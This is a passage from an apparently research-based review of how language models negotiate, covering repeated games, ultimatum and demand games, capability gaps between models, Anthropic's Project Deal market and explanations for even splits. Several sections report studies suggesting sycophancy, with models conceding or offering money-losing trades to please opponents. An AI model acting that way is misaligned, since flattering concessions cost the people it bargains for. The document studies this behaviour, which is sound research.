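| 1 | 40 | 70 | 85 | 30 |
| 2 | 37.5 | 67.5 | 80 | 35 |
| 3 | 35 | 65 | 75 | 40 |
| 4 | – | – | 70 | 45 |
| 5 | – | – | 65 | 50 |

In the negotiation that ended in a deal, both agents had instructions to be fair, and each lowered its demand by 2.5 points a round. They might have been matching each other's concessions, or each might have been conceding at a steady pace regardless of what the other did.

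In the deadlock between two aggressive agents, the self-driving side lowered its claim by 5 points every round, and the human drivers' side raised its claim by 5 points each time. This does not look like tit-for-tat, because neither agent responded in kind. In its private notes, the human drivers' agent called one of the concessions a stalling tactic and took it as a reason to claim more.

This left human drivers with a smaller share than they could have had. If their agent had kept its opening claim of 30%, the two sides would have had a deal in round four. In round five, it could still have taken the 35% that its opponent had left. Instead it claimed 50%, writing that this would avoid the fallback division. The claim actually triggered that division, which gave human drivers 22%. Some of what looks like retaliation in these talks may therefore be a failure to understand the rules.

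### GPT-4's grudge in the prisoner's dilemma

The best-known evidence that models retaliate comes from games that do not involve splitting a fixed sum. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, first posted in 2023 and published in a journal in 2025, Akata, Schulz and colleagues tested GPT-4 and several other models of its time. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 8 points each and two defectors get 5 each. If only one player defects, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing.

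GPT-4 cooperated in every round with an opponent that always cooperated. When another opponent defected in round one and then cooperated in the other nine rounds, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. Tit-for-tat would have defected once in response, in round two, and then returned to cooperation. GPT-4's behavior is closer to grim trigger, a strategy that defects in every round after the opponent's first defection.

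By continuing to defect, GPT-4 earned 90 points, compared with 74 under tit-for-tat, because its opponent went on cooperating. The opponent earned 10, so the two together earned 100 instead of 148. Constant defection is also the equilibrium in theory when the number of rounds is fixed and known. But GPT-4 probably wasn't following that theory, since it cooperated with the always-cooperating opponent even in the last round.

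Akata and colleagues changed the labels, the cover story and the units of payment, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version. It began to cooperate again when they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes. The same information makes people more forgiving.

Against an opponent who keeps defecting in this prisoner's dilemma, a player gets 5 points by defecting too and none by cooperating. In the $100 game above, however, a player who answers a demand for $70 with the same demand gives up $30. A model that defects against a defector might still accept $30 from a tough negotiator, so its retaliation in the prisoner's dilemma is weak evidence of how it would bargain.

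Akata and colleagues' other main game, the Battle of the Sexes, is more like bargaining. The two players have to choose the same option to earn anything, and each prefers a different one. Whoever gets their preferred option earns 10 points and the other earns 7. Against an opponent that alternated between the options, GPT-4 chose its own preferred option in every round. It earned 50 points over ten rounds, when taking turns would have earned it 85. GPT-4 recognized the alternating pattern from round five onwards when asked to predict the opponent's next move, so its choices weren't simply a failure to detect the pattern.

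GPT-4 was sometimes softer on an opponent that always insisted on its own favorite. It gave way in 60% of rounds as Player 1 but never as Player 2. The two positions offer the same payoffs, so the incentives don't explain the difference.

### Do newer models forgive?

Some newer models respond much more clearly to the opponent's last move. Affonso measured how often models cooperated just after an opponent had cooperated and just after one had defected, in games that include several versions of the prisoner's dilemma. These are some of his April 2026 results:

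| Model | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4.1 as close to tit-for-tat and the Gemini 3 models as grudge-holders, partly because the Gemini models cooperate less often after a defection. But GPT-4.1 cooperated less often after a defection than Gemini 3 Pro did, and this rate can't distinguish the two strategies anyway, because both defect right after the opponent does. They differ in how they respond once the opponent cooperates again, which Akata and colleagues test with an opponent that defects only once.

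The Gemini models' lower rates of cooperation after an opponent cooperated might reflect either grudges or defection in the last round. Gemini 3 Pro always defected in the tenth and last round, which would have limited its rate to about 89% even if it had returned every other act of cooperation. Also, the results for the strongest models come from single runs.

Unlike the other models, Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so an opponent could exploit it by defecting. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what the other side did, so its defections were mostly not a response to toughness.

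Affonso's public dataset includes his repeated demand games, so it could also help answer the question for bargaining. A round-by-round analysis could show whether the models that answer defection with defection in the prisoner's dilemma also raise their demands after an opponent makes a greedy one, even when incompatible demands leave both sides with nothing.

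## Do stronger models split more fairly or take more?

A stronger model may split evenly or take more, depending on its opponent. Two capable models might settle on an even split because each predicts that the other will refuse less than half, but a capable model might take more than half from one that bargains badly.

Many of the experiments so far pair a model with a copy of itself. When the two copies agree on how to split $100, the model's average share across the two roles is always $50, even if the buyer takes everything every time. Self-play can show how even the splits are and how often talks fail, but only games between different models can show whether the stronger one takes more.

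### Strong models against themselves

Liang and Xu chose a flagship, a mid-tier and a baseline model from each of OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The table shows how each tier did in self-play. The two sides bargain over a quantity as well as a payment, so they can also lose money by picking the wrong quantity.

| Tier | Deals closed | Rounds | Share of possible surplus achieved | The same, after the cost of delay | Contracts where one side loses money |
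|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |

The flagship models wasted less of the surplus but took longer to agree. After accounting for the delay, they did no better than the baseline models.

The last column matters most for the split. If a deal creates a surplus and one side still loses money, the other side has taken more than the whole surplus. The baseline models agreed to contracts where one side lost money in almost a fifth of their negotiations, and the flagship models never did.

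The flagships avoided the worst deals but still did not split evenly. The buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Of all nine models, OpenAI's flagship had the lowest buyer's share and Alibaba's had the highest. Google's models stayed between 44% and 54% in every tier, so the provider predicted the split better than the tier did.

The discount factors in the prompt explained 90% of the variation in the split that was due to the experiment's design. Capability, the level of demand and who made the first offer together explained the other 10%.

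*The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique and colleagues, 2025) also found no sign that stronger models converge on one way to split. It reran the NegotiationArena games with six models available in late 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, each model bargained with a copy of itself over the sale of an item, with a surplus that ranged from 10 to 90. Sellers got more than half of the surplus when it was small, and buyers did when it was large. The advantage switched at a surplus of about 50 for Claude and about 65 for Gemini.

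An even split at one surplus is weak evidence that a model aims for fairness, because the same model might favor the seller or the buyer at a different surplus. Ríos and colleagues suggest that Gemini values the item more when it is the seller. A simpler explanation is that the seller isn't given the buyer's limit, so it has no basis for asking for more when the surplus is larger.

Ríos and colleagues also drew the seller's cost from 20 to 40 and the buyer's value from 60 to 80, and found that opening prices clustered on round numbers, especially 50. On average, a price of 50 splits the surplus evenly, so a seller who opens there and then concedes anything usually ends up with less than half.

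They report that the opening price strongly predicted the final one, with rank correlations of 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, and conclude that better reasoning doesn't remove anchoring. But they first converted both prices into shares of the surplus, which can create a correlation by itself. Suppose a seller always opens at 50 and always sells at 48. If the seller's cost is 20 and the buyer's value is 60, the seller's two shares are 75% and 70%. If the cost is 40 and the value is 80, they are 25% and 20%. The shares rise and fall together even though neither price changes.

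### Strong models against weak ones

When different models meet, the stronger one usually gets more. Ríos and colleagues ran a sale game with a surplus of 20, in which each model played 20 games as the buyer and 20 as the seller against each of the six models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only one that tended to earn more than its opponents in both roles, while GPT-4.1 mini did poorly in both.

General ability did not fully predict these results. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a weak buyer. GPT-4.1 did much better than GPT-4.1 mini, although the two score similarly on general benchmarks.

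The gap was wider in the version of the ultimatum game that allows counter-offers. As the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 83.35 out of 100. Part of this lead comes from the role, since proposers tend to get the larger share in this game, but Gemini also earned noticeably more than the other proposers.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports a similar pattern in haggling over consumer prices. Models with more parameters got larger discounts as buyers and higher profits as sellers, and GPT-3.5 was the weakest in both roles. The seller's model affected the result more than the buyer's did.

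The seller's model also seems to matter more in Liang and Xu's games between GPT-5.2 and the weaker GPT-5-mini. The next table shows the buyer's share of the surplus. The 52% is an estimate based on their statement that swapping which model sells moves the split by roughly 17 points.

| | GPT-5.2 sells | GPT-5-mini sells |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 buys | 37.9% | about 52% |
| GPT-5-mini buys | 35.2% | 41.9% |

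Averaged over the buyer and seller roles, GPT-5.2 gets about 58% of the surplus against GPT-5-mini, while each model averages 50% against itself. When the opponent is GPT-5.2, using GPT-5-mini instead of GPT-5.2 loses a buyer less than 3 percentage points of the surplus and a seller about 14.

This advantage doesn't hold reliably between providers. In self-play, all three flagships achieved nearly all of the possible surplus. When they played each other, Qwen3-Max was the worst seller and kept only 27% of the surplus. Gemini-3-Pro kept 48% as a seller and 67% as a buyer, for an average of 57.5%. Models that are about equally good at finding an efficient deal can still differ greatly in how much of the surplus they keep.

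### Does a more capable opponent also make the pie bigger?

The largest comparison of strong and weak negotiators uses games with several issues, so its results apply only indirectly to splitting a fixed sum. In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 models. The models allocated items, bargained over treaties or decided together which projects to fund. The researchers measured capability by each model's rating on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one.

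More capable agents produced more value for the group but also took more from weaker agents. Zhang and colleagues report that the shift from fair to exploitative play occurs within the capability range of current frontier models. They conclude that choosing a more capable agent doesn't guarantee that everyone will be better off.

In games with several issues, a weaker agent can sometimes take a smaller share without ending up worse off. If a better opponent finds trades that raise the total from $100 to $120, the weaker agent needs only 41.7% of it to match an even split of the original $100. A fixed sum can't grow this way, so the two sides can gain jointly only by closing more deals. Suppose two weak agents close 90% of their $100 negotiations and split the money evenly, for an average of $45 each. If one side upgrades to a stronger model and they close every deal at 58–42, the other side's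 average falls to $42.

Judging whether an agent takes too much also requires a standard of fairness. The thesis version of the project, *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution for the item and treaty games, which is the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If two sides divide $100 and get nothing without a deal, the solution is $50 each, because 50 × 50 is larger than the product for any other split, such as 60 × 40. With several issues, the solution depends on how much each side values each item, so giving both sides the same number of items may be unfair.

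The two versions seem to differ on treaties. The thesis lists them among the games with the strongest signs of exploitation, while the conference abstract calls treaty bargaining the game least affected by capability gaps. Another version of the abstract for *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* says that results don't rise steadily with capability when competition is high. Splitting a fixed sum is the most competitive form of bargaining, so a smooth trend across all of the games may not apply to it.

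Giving a model more room to reason before each reply didn't reliably improve its results, possibly because it lacked information that reasoning can't supply, such as the opponent's limit. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 language-model agents in price bargaining, offers some support for this explanation. Smaller agents struggled to use the opponent's hidden type even when the researchers revealed it, while stronger agents mainly had trouble deciding what to do when they were uncertain. All 13 agents, even the stronger ones, earned less when the negotiation contained useful cues about the opponent.

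### A market for employees' belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested stronger and weaker agents on items that people actually wanted to trade. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received a $100 budget, and Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained in a Slack marketplace without asking them for approval.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5 in two of the runs. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The participants didn't know which run would count until they had completed a survey.

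Opus got better prices than Haiku both as a seller and as a buyer. Comparing sales of the same item across 782 transactions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price of $20.05, but they could be a much larger share of the surplus. For example, if a seller would accept $15 and a buyer would pay $25, raising the price by $2.68 gives the seller another 27% of the $10 surplus.

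People with Opus agents got better prices and also closed about two more deals each. Opus was about 7 percentage points more likely to sell any given item, but that difference was just short of statistical significance.

The same buyer paid $65 for one seller's broken folding bike when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. In an all-Opus run, the seller asked for $75, the buyer offered $55, and they settled at the midpoint, $65. The buyer's agent had already announced a budget of up to $100, so the seller probably could have got more. Two strong agents can therefore still split the difference between their opening offers, even when one has revealed its limit.

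Some of the price gaps may not reflect bargaining skill alone. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of $5.55. But these averages cover different sets of items, and the estimate that adjusts for the item is less than half as large. Anthropic also notes that the agents chose their own trading partners, so part of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities. A lab-grown ruby, for instance, sold for more than Opus's asking price because several buyers bid for it.

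The items were real, but nobody carried out the deals between Opus and Haiku. Participants carried out only the deals from an all-Opus run, in which the agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The participants were also colleagues at the company that makes both models, and the market was friendly.

People barely noticed that Haiku had got them worse prices. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be chance. A user who sees only a plausible price can't easily tell that another agent would have got a better one.

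Asking an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear benefit. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of the difference came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay significantly less. A pilot of this size could have missed a modest effect.

### Why one study found no improvement

Shah and colleagues claim that language models do not get better at negotiating as the models improve. Their evidence comes from the house sale, in which four small OpenAI models bargained with copies of themselves. People in the same sale settled midway between the buyer's and seller's limits.

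The four models show no improvement by that human standard. GPT-4.1-nano, the smallest in the GPT-4.1 family, came closer to the midpoint than GPT-4.1-mini or the reasoning model o4-mini.

Distance from the midpoint measures how evenly two copies of a model split the surplus, not how well the model bargains. When GPT-4.1-mini sold the house to itself for $225,000, the price was the best possible for the buyer and the worst possible for the seller. A much better negotiator could produce the same result if it was also strong in one role and weak in the other.

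The disagreement with Ríos and colleagues comes mostly from which models play each other, not from the type of game. Both studies have a buyer and a seller haggle over a single price without knowing each other's limit, and both include GPT-4.1-mini. Ríos and colleagues had it play stronger opponents, and it did poorly in both roles. In self-play, neither study finds that better models settle on even splits.

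One part of the claim survives this objection. Self-play can still show whether a model uses a strong position, and the sellers in the house sale did not. With the house details included, Shah and colleagues report these median prices for a buyer with other options and no hurry, and for a buyer with no other options and an urgent need to move:

| Model | Strong buyer pays | Weak buyer pays |
|---|---|---|
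| GPT-4.1-mini | $230,000 | $233,800 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $235,000 | $235,000 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 |
| o4-mini | $235,000 | $233,800 |

Only GPT-4.1-mini's strong buyer paid less than its weak one, and o4-mini's paid slightly more. These models seem bad at using an advantage. But all four are small models from 2024 and 2025, so we can't tell from these results whether larger or newer ones have the same problem.

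### Newer models are not always tougher

An upgrade can also change how a model treats an opponent in ways that have little to do with capability. Affonso compared generations of models in the prisoner's dilemma and other games where both sides can gain by cooperating. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini and 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

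These figures partly mix the effects of size and generation. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, close to the rate for the old GPT-4o Mini. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 39% of the time and its larger Sonnet and Opus models about 70%, with little difference between versions 4.5 and 4.6.

In Affonso's results, GPT-4o Mini defects 49.7% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 93.7%, which is less than double. Yet he warns that a company moving from the first model to the second would see its agent defect 33 times as often. The 33 is actually the ratio of GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate to GPT-5 Nano's.

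Affonso also suggests that agents from different providers will be interchangeable in zero-sum settings, because all 25 models had similar scores for competitiveness. Those scores come from auctions and a game about dividing forces between battlefields. In bargaining, Liang and Xu found large differences between providers, and OpenAI's newest models made lower ultimatum offers and higher demands in Affonso's own data. Similar scores in the other games are therefore not a reason to expect similar splits in bargaining.

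### Language models against specialized negotiators

A stronger language model may still be weak compared with software built only to bargain. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine language models with 1 to 72 billion parameters in a simulated freight market, along with specialized bargaining programs. The models lost significantly to the two strongest programs in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. One of these programs chooses prices by calculating their expected value, and the other learned to imitate a stronger negotiator's offers. Neither is one of the simpler programs, which follow fixed concession rules.

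Results in this market depend on more than how two sides split a sum. Each shipper negotiates with several carriers at once, and a matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, giving shippers their cheapest options first where possible. A carrier that holds out for a high price can therefore reach a deal and still lose the shipment to a cheaper rival. An agent also forfeits a negotiation if it makes an offer outside its allowed range or takes back an earlier concession. Some language models make such moves. GPT-4o-mini, for example, lowered its bid while haggling over a camera.

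De Avila-Armenta and colleagues single out two 70-billion-parameter models, which had very different results. Llama 3.3 had the highest average profit of all twelve participants on the shippers' side, though its lead was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-R1 ended up with a shipment only 2.5% of the time, because its answers took longer than the 90-second limit on the researchers' single-GPU workstation. Its result is therefore weak evidence of how well it bargains. None of the nine models is close in size to the frontier models of 2026.

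## Why do models settle at half, or give way?

Models often settle near an even split, and many give away more than the opponent could have forced them to. There are at least six possible explanations, and several could be true at once. A model might offer half for one reason and accept $20 out of $100 for another. Most of the new evidence below comes from games with several issues or more than two players, so it applies only indirectly to bargaining over a fixed sum.

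### Half as an obvious meeting point

A demand game has many equilibria, and players can't tell from theory alone which one to aim for. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that people solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, people trying to name the same number from 1 to 100 as a stranger tend to choose 1, 50 or 100. Half of a sum stands out too, and models have learned from a lot of text in which people split things evenly.

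If models choose half because it stands out, they should do so most often when they know little about each other. They should also switch to another division if that one stands out more.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on focal points, using 28 multiple-choice questions from an earlier experiment with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had three versions, which asked the player to pick any answer, guess what another person would pick, or try to match another person's answer.

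The score is the chance that two randomly chosen players give the same answer, multiplied by the number of options. With four options, random answers score about 1 and perfect agreement scores 4. If seven of ten players choose one option and the other three all choose a second, the chance of a match is 48/90, or 53%, and the score is 2.1.

The models matched each other more often than people did when they only had to pick an answer. When the task was to coordinate, they stayed competitive on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones. There, GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, favored central options, while people used a wider range of cues. A pull towards the center would fit a preference for half, the midpoint between nothing and everything. More reasoning didn't improve coordination, and the model's longer reasoning often ended in an arbitrary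 rule, such as choosing the first option in a shuffled list.

None of these questions involves dividing money, but the study's Bargaining Table game is closer to that. Two players have positions on a 9-by-9 board with disks of different values, and each player separately assigns every disk to one of the two. If they agree on who gets a disk, that player receives its value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. The obvious rule is to give each disk to the nearer player, and GPT-oss-120B's results were close to those of a program that does this. Under that rule, the split depends on where the disks are, so a focal point can also lead a model away from an even split.

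GPT-oss-120B averaged 28.5 points against recorded human choices, and the humans averaged 32.0. The smaller GPT-oss-20B also averaged 28.5, but its human opponents averaged only 18.8. So the larger model's better coordination benefited the humans. Telling the larger model to be greedy lowered its average to 27.3.

*Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) looked directly for equal splits. In its game, two agents share a stock of resources such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need a particular mix. After exchanging up to five messages each, they submit their purchases at the same time. As in the demand game, both get nothing if together they ask for more than there is. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, and played 2,880 rounds.

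Both agents asked for the same quantity of a resource in 12.5% of rounds, and 48.8% of those rounds missed the best joint result. Yao and colleagues call these equal requests "perfunctory fairness," a safe shortcut that saves the agents from finding out what each needs. But about 48% of all rounds missed the best result, based on the average of the success rates the paper reports for each pairing. If both figures count rounds in which the agents asked for too much, equal requests did no worse than the rest. Some agents may also have made equal requests because their projects happened to need the same amounts.

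The stronger evidence comes from 120 games in which Qwen and GPT-5 mini could see each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds with equal requests and a poor result fell from 5.0% to 1.7%. This fits the idea that agents use half as a fallback when they know little. But the pairs did not find the best result more often, partly because they now tended to stick with an early plan that could have been better.

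Focal points can't explain every even split. In the dictator game, one side decides the split alone, so it has nobody to coordinate with, yet a Llama model discussed below gave away 46% of the money. A strong focal point should also make demands cluster at half, but average demands in Affonso's demand games varied considerably between models.

### Training models to be agreeable

Developers usually train chatbots on human feedback. People compare answers, and the training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. If raters like agreeable answers, the model may learn to agree even when it shouldn't, a habit researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic model would look for offers the other side will accept, even at its own expense. It should concede more after this training than before it, and more to an opponent who sounds displeased.

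*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 216 people with two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Three players start with 10 chips of each color. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, while each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for every other color. Each player proposes three trades and keeps whatever value they gain. The models started from the same positions as the people, and each group contained only one kind of player.

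People usually offered about as many chips as they asked for, but the models often offered more, sometimes five chips for one. Some of the models' proposals would have lost them money. Other models usually accepted. GPT-4o's groups still gained about as much as the human groups. In the version with three colors, they gained 62% of the maximum and the human groups gained 59%. These totals don't show how much a generous member loses, because whatever that member gives away goes to someone else in the group.

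The human trades didn't necessarily split the gains evenly either. If a blue chip is worth $0.45 to its owner and $0.95 to a buyer, and they swap it for one green chip, the owner gains 5 cents and the buyer gains 45 cents. People may have settled on one-for-one trades as an obvious point of agreement, without working out an even split.

Qian and colleagues suggest three causes of the models' generosity: training on cooperative conversations, passivity because the models get no feedback on their results during the game, and a learned dislike of unequal outcomes. They call the causes "opaque," and their experiment can't separate their effects.

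Feng, Chen and He (2026), in *SidConArena*, describe similar politeness in models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Their agents trade goods, run production and bid in auctions under the rules of a board game. In one example, an agent held a scarce token that several others wanted. It accepted the first offer as reasonable, without making a counter-offer or asking the other buyers to bid.

Feng and colleagues found this pattern by reading game logs, and they don't report how often it occurred. The agents also misjudged what goods were worth, which can look like giving way. GPT-4o-mini gave goods with a listed value of 3 for one with a value of 1. But Qwen-Plus asked for goods worth 5.5 in return for one worth 1, which is hard to explain as agreeableness.

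In August 2026, Albayaydh and Zhao proposed sycophancy as a cause of early concessions and even splits in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* They tested two Llama models, each negotiating against itself over 100 units of good A and 100 of good B. In their main example, one agent values A at 2 points a unit and B at 1, and the other has the opposite values. The best deal gives each agent all of its preferred good, for a total of 400 points. Splitting both goods in half gives 300, or 75% of the maximum. In free conversation, the two models' deals averaged 75% and 76% of the maximum.

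Other divisions give the same total as an even split, so this may not reflect a preference for even splits, though it looks like one. If one agent gets 90 units of each good and the other gets 10 of each, the total is also 300. In one of the transcripts that Albayaydh and Zhao quote, the agents agreed on 60 units of A and 40 of B, worth 320 points with the values above. Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge that their experiments don't test whether sycophancy is the cause.

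None of these three studies compares a model before and after training on human feedback, so they don't show that this training makes models concede. The training can't be the whole explanation either, because GPT-5 mini is also a commercial assistant and it made very low offers in the ultimatum game. The other models Araujo and Uhlig tested, some of which were far more generous, might have had different feedback or learned different habits.

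### Reciting the textbook answer

A model may recognize the ultimatum game and repeat what it has read about it. But the game has two well-known answers: the lopsided split that game theory predicts and the more even one that people usually choose. A model that repeats what it has read could therefore play either tough or fair, which makes this explanation hard to refute.

This explanation predicts that a model will play differently when the payoffs stay the same but the wording no longer resembles the textbook, and that it will keep giving the usual answer when a changed rule makes that answer wrong. The main evidence so far is that GPT-4 became pickier when Bianchi and colleagues added a turn to the game.

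Albayaydh and Zhao's auction may be another case. Three bidders value an item at 40, 65 and 90. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the textbook advice is for bidders to bid what the item is worth to them. The bidder with the highest value did this in all 30 auctions with Llama 4 Scout, but in only one of 30 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

The larger model may have known the rule or just repeated the value in its prompt. An auction in which the winner pays its own bid could distinguish the two. A bidder there can profit only by bidding below its value, so another bid of 90 would suggest that the model was copying the number.

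GPT-4o offered generous trades in a game that Qian and colleagues designed to be new to the models. It had no standard answer to repeat, so recitation doesn't explain its concessions.

### Knowing what the opponent wants without using it

A model might understand its opponent well and still make poor offers. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, May 2026) tested this with a car sale that had ten terms, including price, delivery time, color and warranty. The buyer and the seller each had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some conditions, one or both sides got a ranked list of the other's priorities. Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model, played both sides in 100 sales per condition. On the scale below, 0 is no better than walking away and 1 is the ideal deal.

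| Who sees the other side's priorities | Buyer's average | Seller's average | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score by 0.069, lowered the seller's by 0.044, and made more talks fail. These averages may cover only closed deals, as they do in the paper's second experiment. If so, the information helps neither side once failed talks are counted as zero. The buyer's average barely changes, from 0.566 to 0.561, while the seller's falls by about a fifth, from 0.388 to 0.314.

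The models did know what their opponents wanted. Cosentino and colleagues used another model to extract the priorities that each agent mentioned in its reasoning. By the middle of the talks, informed buyers identified the seller's priorities with over 70% accuracy.

They then checked whether an agent that conceded something also gained on the terms it cared about most. For example, a seller who learns that the buyer wants an extended warranty could add one and raise the price. On turns when agents conceded something, their gains were usually close to zero or negative. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was within about $1,000 of the price when the buyer gave way instead.

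The final price depended much more on the first price named than on how much either side cared about price. Agents did no better when both had to write down, before each offer, what they would give and what they wanted in return. Among informed agents, this requirement raised the failure rate from 13% to 20% and barely changed the scores.

Yao and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action. They used only problems that each model could solve alone when given full information, but pairs of agents reached the best result in about half the rounds.

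When two sides split a fixed sum, they can't trade something else, such as a warranty, for a higher price, and each already knows that the other wants more money. The useful thing to know is the opponent's limit. Models can fail to use this knowledge too, as the agent selling the broken bike in Anthropic's market probably did after hearing the buyer's budget.

Informed sellers that ignored their information would do as well as uninformed ones. Informed sellers do worse, so something else must push their offers towards the buyer. The model may have learned that sellers accommodate customers. General agreeableness is a less likely cause, because the same model tended to offer what its opponent wanted when it was selling and to withhold it when it was buying. A ranked list also has limited value, because even an expert seller couldn't tell from it how little the buyer would accept.

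### Generosity inside the model

Researchers can also look inside a model for what produces its generous choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*. They used the dictator game, with 100 units to divide. With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4% on average, compared with about 28% for people.

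Zhang and colleagues wrote pairs of prompts that differed in a single word, which made the model either generous or selfish. The model gave 49.1% with the generous prompts and 22.1% with the selfish ones. The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under the two kinds of prompt.

That activity is a long list of numbers in each layer, with many signals mixed together. To separate the signals, Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, additional networks that rewrite the numbers as a combination of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to recognizable ideas. Out of more than 8 million features, they picked the 2,048 most strongly associated with the difference between the two prompts.

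To find out whether these features affect giving, they used activation patching, which meant keeping the prompt the same and replacing the features' values with those from the opposite prompt. They did this separately for features most active in multi-step reasoning tasks and features most active in quick, associative tasks. Under the generous prompt, replacing the 328 reasoning features lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the gap between the prompts. Replacing the 327 associative features lowered it by only 1.0 point, and replacing a random group of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6.

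They also combined the differences into a steering vector, a set of numbers that they could add to or subtract from the model's internal activity under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved the gifts towards half, and subtracting it moved them towards zero. The vector also worked in other games. In a trust game, where an investor hands money to a partner who may return some of it, adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2%, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%. The vector had almost no effect on three puzzles with numerical answers, so it doesn't simply make the model write larger numbers.

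In the ultimatum game, adding the vector raised both the model's offers and the minimum it would accept. This looks more like concern for fairness than a tendency to please, which by itself would lower that minimum.

The features may have more to do with selfishness than with generosity. Compared with the neutral prompt, the generous prompt raised giving by less than 3 percentage points, while the selfish prompt lowered it by 24, so the contrast mostly shows what changes when the model has to act selfishly. Among the features that Zhang and colleagues linked to strategy, 67% favored words related to self-interest, such as "zero," and 33% favored words related to fairness, such as "equal."

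The experiment shows that these features can change the split, but it doesn't show how the model acquired them. They could come from human text, from training on human feedback or from both. Meta publishes a version of Llama 3.1 8B from before its chat training, so researchers could check whether that version has the same features and gives as much. The experiment also tested only one small model making single decisions, so it doesn't show whether the features make a model give way under pressure.

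### When giving way is the right move

Some concessions may be good play, because holding out against an opponent who will never move earns nothing. But a stubborn opponent and a bluffing one look the same at first.

Suppose two players are dividing $100 over five rounds, with no penalty for waiting. A quarter of opponents never move from a demand for $80, and each of the others has a 30% chance of dropping to $50 after every refusal. A player who accepts $20 immediately gets $20. Refusing four times and then accepting whatever is on offer in round five yields about $37 on average, while never accepting $20 yields about $28.50. Giving way is therefore correct only in the last round, when an opponent who has refused to move four times is more likely than not to be one who never moves.

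A purely selfish proposer can also have a good reason to offer half. Suppose it thinks the responder's minimum is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $50. An offer of $30 has a 60% chance of being accepted and earns the proposer $42 on average. An offer of $40 earns $48 on average, and an offer of $50 always earns $50.

Qian and colleagues tested software agents that calculate in this way. Before proposing a trade, the agents multiply their own gain by the estimated chance that somebody will accept, and they update their estimates after every response. As responders, they accept any trade that leaves them better off. Groups of these agents reached 74% to 80% of the maximum gain, more than the people or the language models reached.

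Although these agents accepted small gains, they asked for more chips than they offered, and the other agents often refused. They played only against copies of themselves. An opponent that knew their rule could get them to accept a gain of one cent every time.

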